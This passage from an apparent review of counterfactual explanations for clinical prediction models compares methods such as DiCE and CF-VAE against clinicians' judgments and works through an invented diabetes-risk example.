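DiCE's explanations had perfect validity but convinced the physicians less often than CF-VAE's for both treatments. In one case, to explain why a patient would not need a vasopressor, DiCE changed the oxygen saturation from 98 to −98 and the heart rate from 60 to −60. It left blood pressure unchanged, although vasopressors are given to raise it. For the same patient, CF-VAE lowered the systolic pressure from 100 to 70.

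If the physicians saw only valid counterfactuals, multiplying the two columns estimates the share of patients who would get one that is both valid and convincing. For vasopressors, that share is 62% with CF-VAE and 23% with DiCE. For ventilators, it is 54% with CF-VAE and 40% with DiCE.

Missing limits may explain much of DiCE's poor result. The models received each measurement as a starting level and a slope, so a program can combine an ordinary level with a steep slope and produce an impossible reading. A simple check on the final values would have caught this. Each percentage in the last column is based on only 30 ratings (23% is seven out of 30), and the researchers don't report how often the three physicians agreed.

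The test also mixes the quality of the explanation with the quality of the model. Suppose a model has learned that a falling heart rate means that a patient needs a vasopressor. Physicians would reject a counterfactual that revealed this, even though it described the model accurately. Their rejection would help a developer find the model's error. *Explaining counterfactual images* (Traynis, 2023) describes this use in dermatology, where physicians pick out the medically meaningful features in counterfactual images to audit a classifier.

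### Letting the clinician choose what may change

The heart attack system in *Acute myocardial infarction prognosis prediction with reliable and interpretable artificial intelligence system* gives the clinician more control. It predicts death in hospital and within six or 12 months, using records of more than 15,000 Korean patients. The clinician picks the inputs that may vary, such as a drug prescribed at discharge, and sets limits on the dose. DiCE then searches only within those limits. This is a simple way to deal with actionability, because the program never proposes a change the clinician hasn't considered.

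In the first published example, the system predicted a 95% chance that a 62-year-old man would die within 12 months. His heart was pumping weakly and he had left hospital without a beta-blocker, a drug that reduces the heart's workload. The doctor let the system vary beta-blockers, and it calculated that 4.59 mg of bisoprolol would lower the predicted risk to 38%.

The predicted effect of the beta-blocker agrees in direction with treatment guidelines, as the researchers stress, but it is too large to be believable. The predicted risk of death falls by 60%, whereas deaths fell by about a quarter in CAPRICORN, a trial of another beta-blocker that the researchers cite. The prediction probably also reflects other differences between patients, since those too ill for a beta-blocker would have been more likely to die anyway. The model also uses drugs prescribed at discharge to predict death in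 hospital, although patients who die there are never discharged.

In the second example, a 69-year-old man also had a predicted risk of 95%. The doctor asked about clopidogrel, which prevents clots, and the prediction stayed at 95%. A reader could easily conclude that the drug wouldn't help him, although the researchers call this class of drug essential after a heart attack. The figure may also have stayed the same partly because the system adjusts its scores by sorting them into bins and giving every patient in a bin the same risk, so a modest improvement might not change the displayed number.

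The researchers present the adjusted scores as actual likelihoods. At best, this means about 95 of every 100 patients with a score of 95% die. That is an association and does not show the effect of a new prescription. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not thoroughly study how the system affects clinicians.

Showing how much each change contributes can also help the reader. *Enhancing the Value of Counterfactual Explanations for Deep Learning* (Jia, McDermid and Habli, 2021) does this for a model that predicts whether a patient is ready to come off a ventilator. For one patient, DiCE found four counterfactuals. The first changed five inputs and lowered the predicted chance of needing to stay on the ventilator from 93% to 27%. The ventilator mode accounted for 38 percentage points of the fall, the pressure setting for 23 and a breathing trial for 6. The other two contributed less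 than one point each, so a doctor could ignore them.

The attribution scores don't show whether a change makes sense. In the fourth counterfactual, the largest contribution comes from a sedation scale that moves from −1 (drowsy) to 2 (agitated), but a doctor would not want a patient to be agitated in order to remove the ventilator. Jia and colleagues did not ask any clinicians, but they combined a counterfactual with attribution scores, and many of Brown and colleagues' participants wanted to see several types of explanation together.

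### Clinical rating scales

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, propose a standard way to collect clinicians' opinions. Their checklist has 14 items, and clinicians score three of them on four-point scales:

- **Relevance** runs from "very irrelevant" to "very relevant" to the clinical task.
- **Coherence** runs from "very incoherent" to "very coherent" and covers agreement with clinical reasoning.
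- **Actionability** runs from "not actionable" to "highly actionable".

They recommend using several experts and not adding the three scores together. A long hospital stay, for example, signals a higher risk of deterioration, but a clinician can't undo the days already spent there, so it would score well on relevance and badly on actionability. The readmission counterfactuals in Emekçi's thesis were allowed to change length of stay, so they would have this problem.

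Brankovic and colleagues consider counterfactuals harder to validate than attributions, because someone has to judge whether each proposed change is plausible. They warn that counterfactuals may be impractical in intensive care, where they can overload clinicians who have to act quickly, and consider them more useful when clinicians have time to think. This could partly explain the comments in Brown and colleagues' study, where the patients might deteriorate within a day, but none of the studies described here compared urgent and unhurried settings. The checklist is provisional, and its examples are hypothetical.

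### Do the usual scores predict clinicians' opinions?

Of the studies in this section, only that of Nagesh and colleagues compares a standard score with clinicians' ratings of competing counterfactual methods. Physicians rated CF-VAE above DiCE, but DiCE had the higher validity. The study's plausibility measure, which estimated how common such a record is among real patients, agreed with the physicians, and only 2% of DiCE's counterfactuals scored higher on it than CF-VAE's. With only two methods, though, any measure has an even chance of matching the physicians' ranking.

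The evidence on sparsity is indirect. In the survey by Brown and colleagues, 30 of 39 participants preferred an attribution with only the top few inputs, and 32 of 38 preferred a short rule, but participants were not asked the same question about counterfactuals. In the two diabetes examples, all seven clinicians accepted the targets that changed seven inputs, but only four accepted those that changed five. The size and direction of the BMI change probably mattered more to them than the number of inputs changed.

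None of these studies tested redundancy or diversity against clinicians' ratings. A simple way to test redundancy would be to show some doctors counterfactual C and others the same record without its unnecessary blood pressure change, then ask both groups which changes the patient needs.

There is even less evidence about clinicians' decisions. The closest comes from Brown and colleagues' study, where a counterfactual changed about half an entry on average in a top-five list, which is not a treatment decision. None of the studies followed patients to see whether they did better. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that researchers have not sufficiently evaluated how effective explanations in clinical decision support are in real medical settings.

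### How a clinician might read A to D

Suppose a doctor sees all four counterfactuals for the invented patient, who has a glucose of 6.5, a BMI of 31 and a blood pressure of 140. Following Jia and colleagues, the table shows how much each change lowers the score from its starting value of 1.8.

| Counterfactual | Glucose | BMI | Pressure | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (glucose 5.4) | 0.88 | – | – | 0.92 |
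| B (glucose 6.0, BMI 26) | 0.40 | 0.50 | – | 0.90 |
| C (glucose 5.5, BMI 27, pressure 130) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| D (BMI 25, pressure 120) | – | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Before reading the counterfactuals, the doctor should ask whether the high-risk prediction is believable, given how often the model is right for patients like this one. The doctor can then use them first to check the measurements. Counterfactual A shows that the prediction depends on a glucose of 5.5 or more, if nothing else changes. If the patient had eaten before the blood test, the true fasting value might be below that, and the doctor should repeat the test before discussing treatment. Repeating the blood pressure reading would be less useful, because even if nerves had raised it by 20 mmHg, the corrected score would be 1.4, which is still high risk.

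As a treatment goal, counterfactual A has the advantage of requiring only one change, but it leaves almost no room for error. It also doesn't show how to lower the glucose, and the doctor has to consult trials to learn the wider effects of a drug or a change of diet.

B seems to require a smaller change in glucose, but a BMI of 26 means losing about 15 kg at a height of 1.75 m. If the patient loses only 12 kg, the score is 1.0 and the prediction remains high risk. A glucose of 6.0 is also above 5.6, the level that Lenatti and colleagues use for prediabetes. If the patient reached both of B's targets, the model would predict low risk, but the doctor would still want to keep testing.

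C is the easiest to misread, because a patient could think all three changes are necessary. The model's prediction changes with the glucose change and either the weight or the blood pressure change. C's wide margin makes it the best of the four as a description of general improvement. A doctor could present it that way and let the patient choose whether to begin with weight or blood pressure.

D leaves glucose at 6.5, which could still be harmful, so the doctor would follow it up. D also requires a weight loss of about 18 kg, which is demanding. However, a real patient who lost that much weight would probably also see their glucose fall. With the invented effects from the previous section, a BMI of 25 would bring blood pressure to 125 and glucose to 5.9 without further treatment, for a score of 0.42.

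The four records cover only three inputs. They omit the patient's LDL, family history, kidney function and current drugs, any of which could change what the doctor should treat first.
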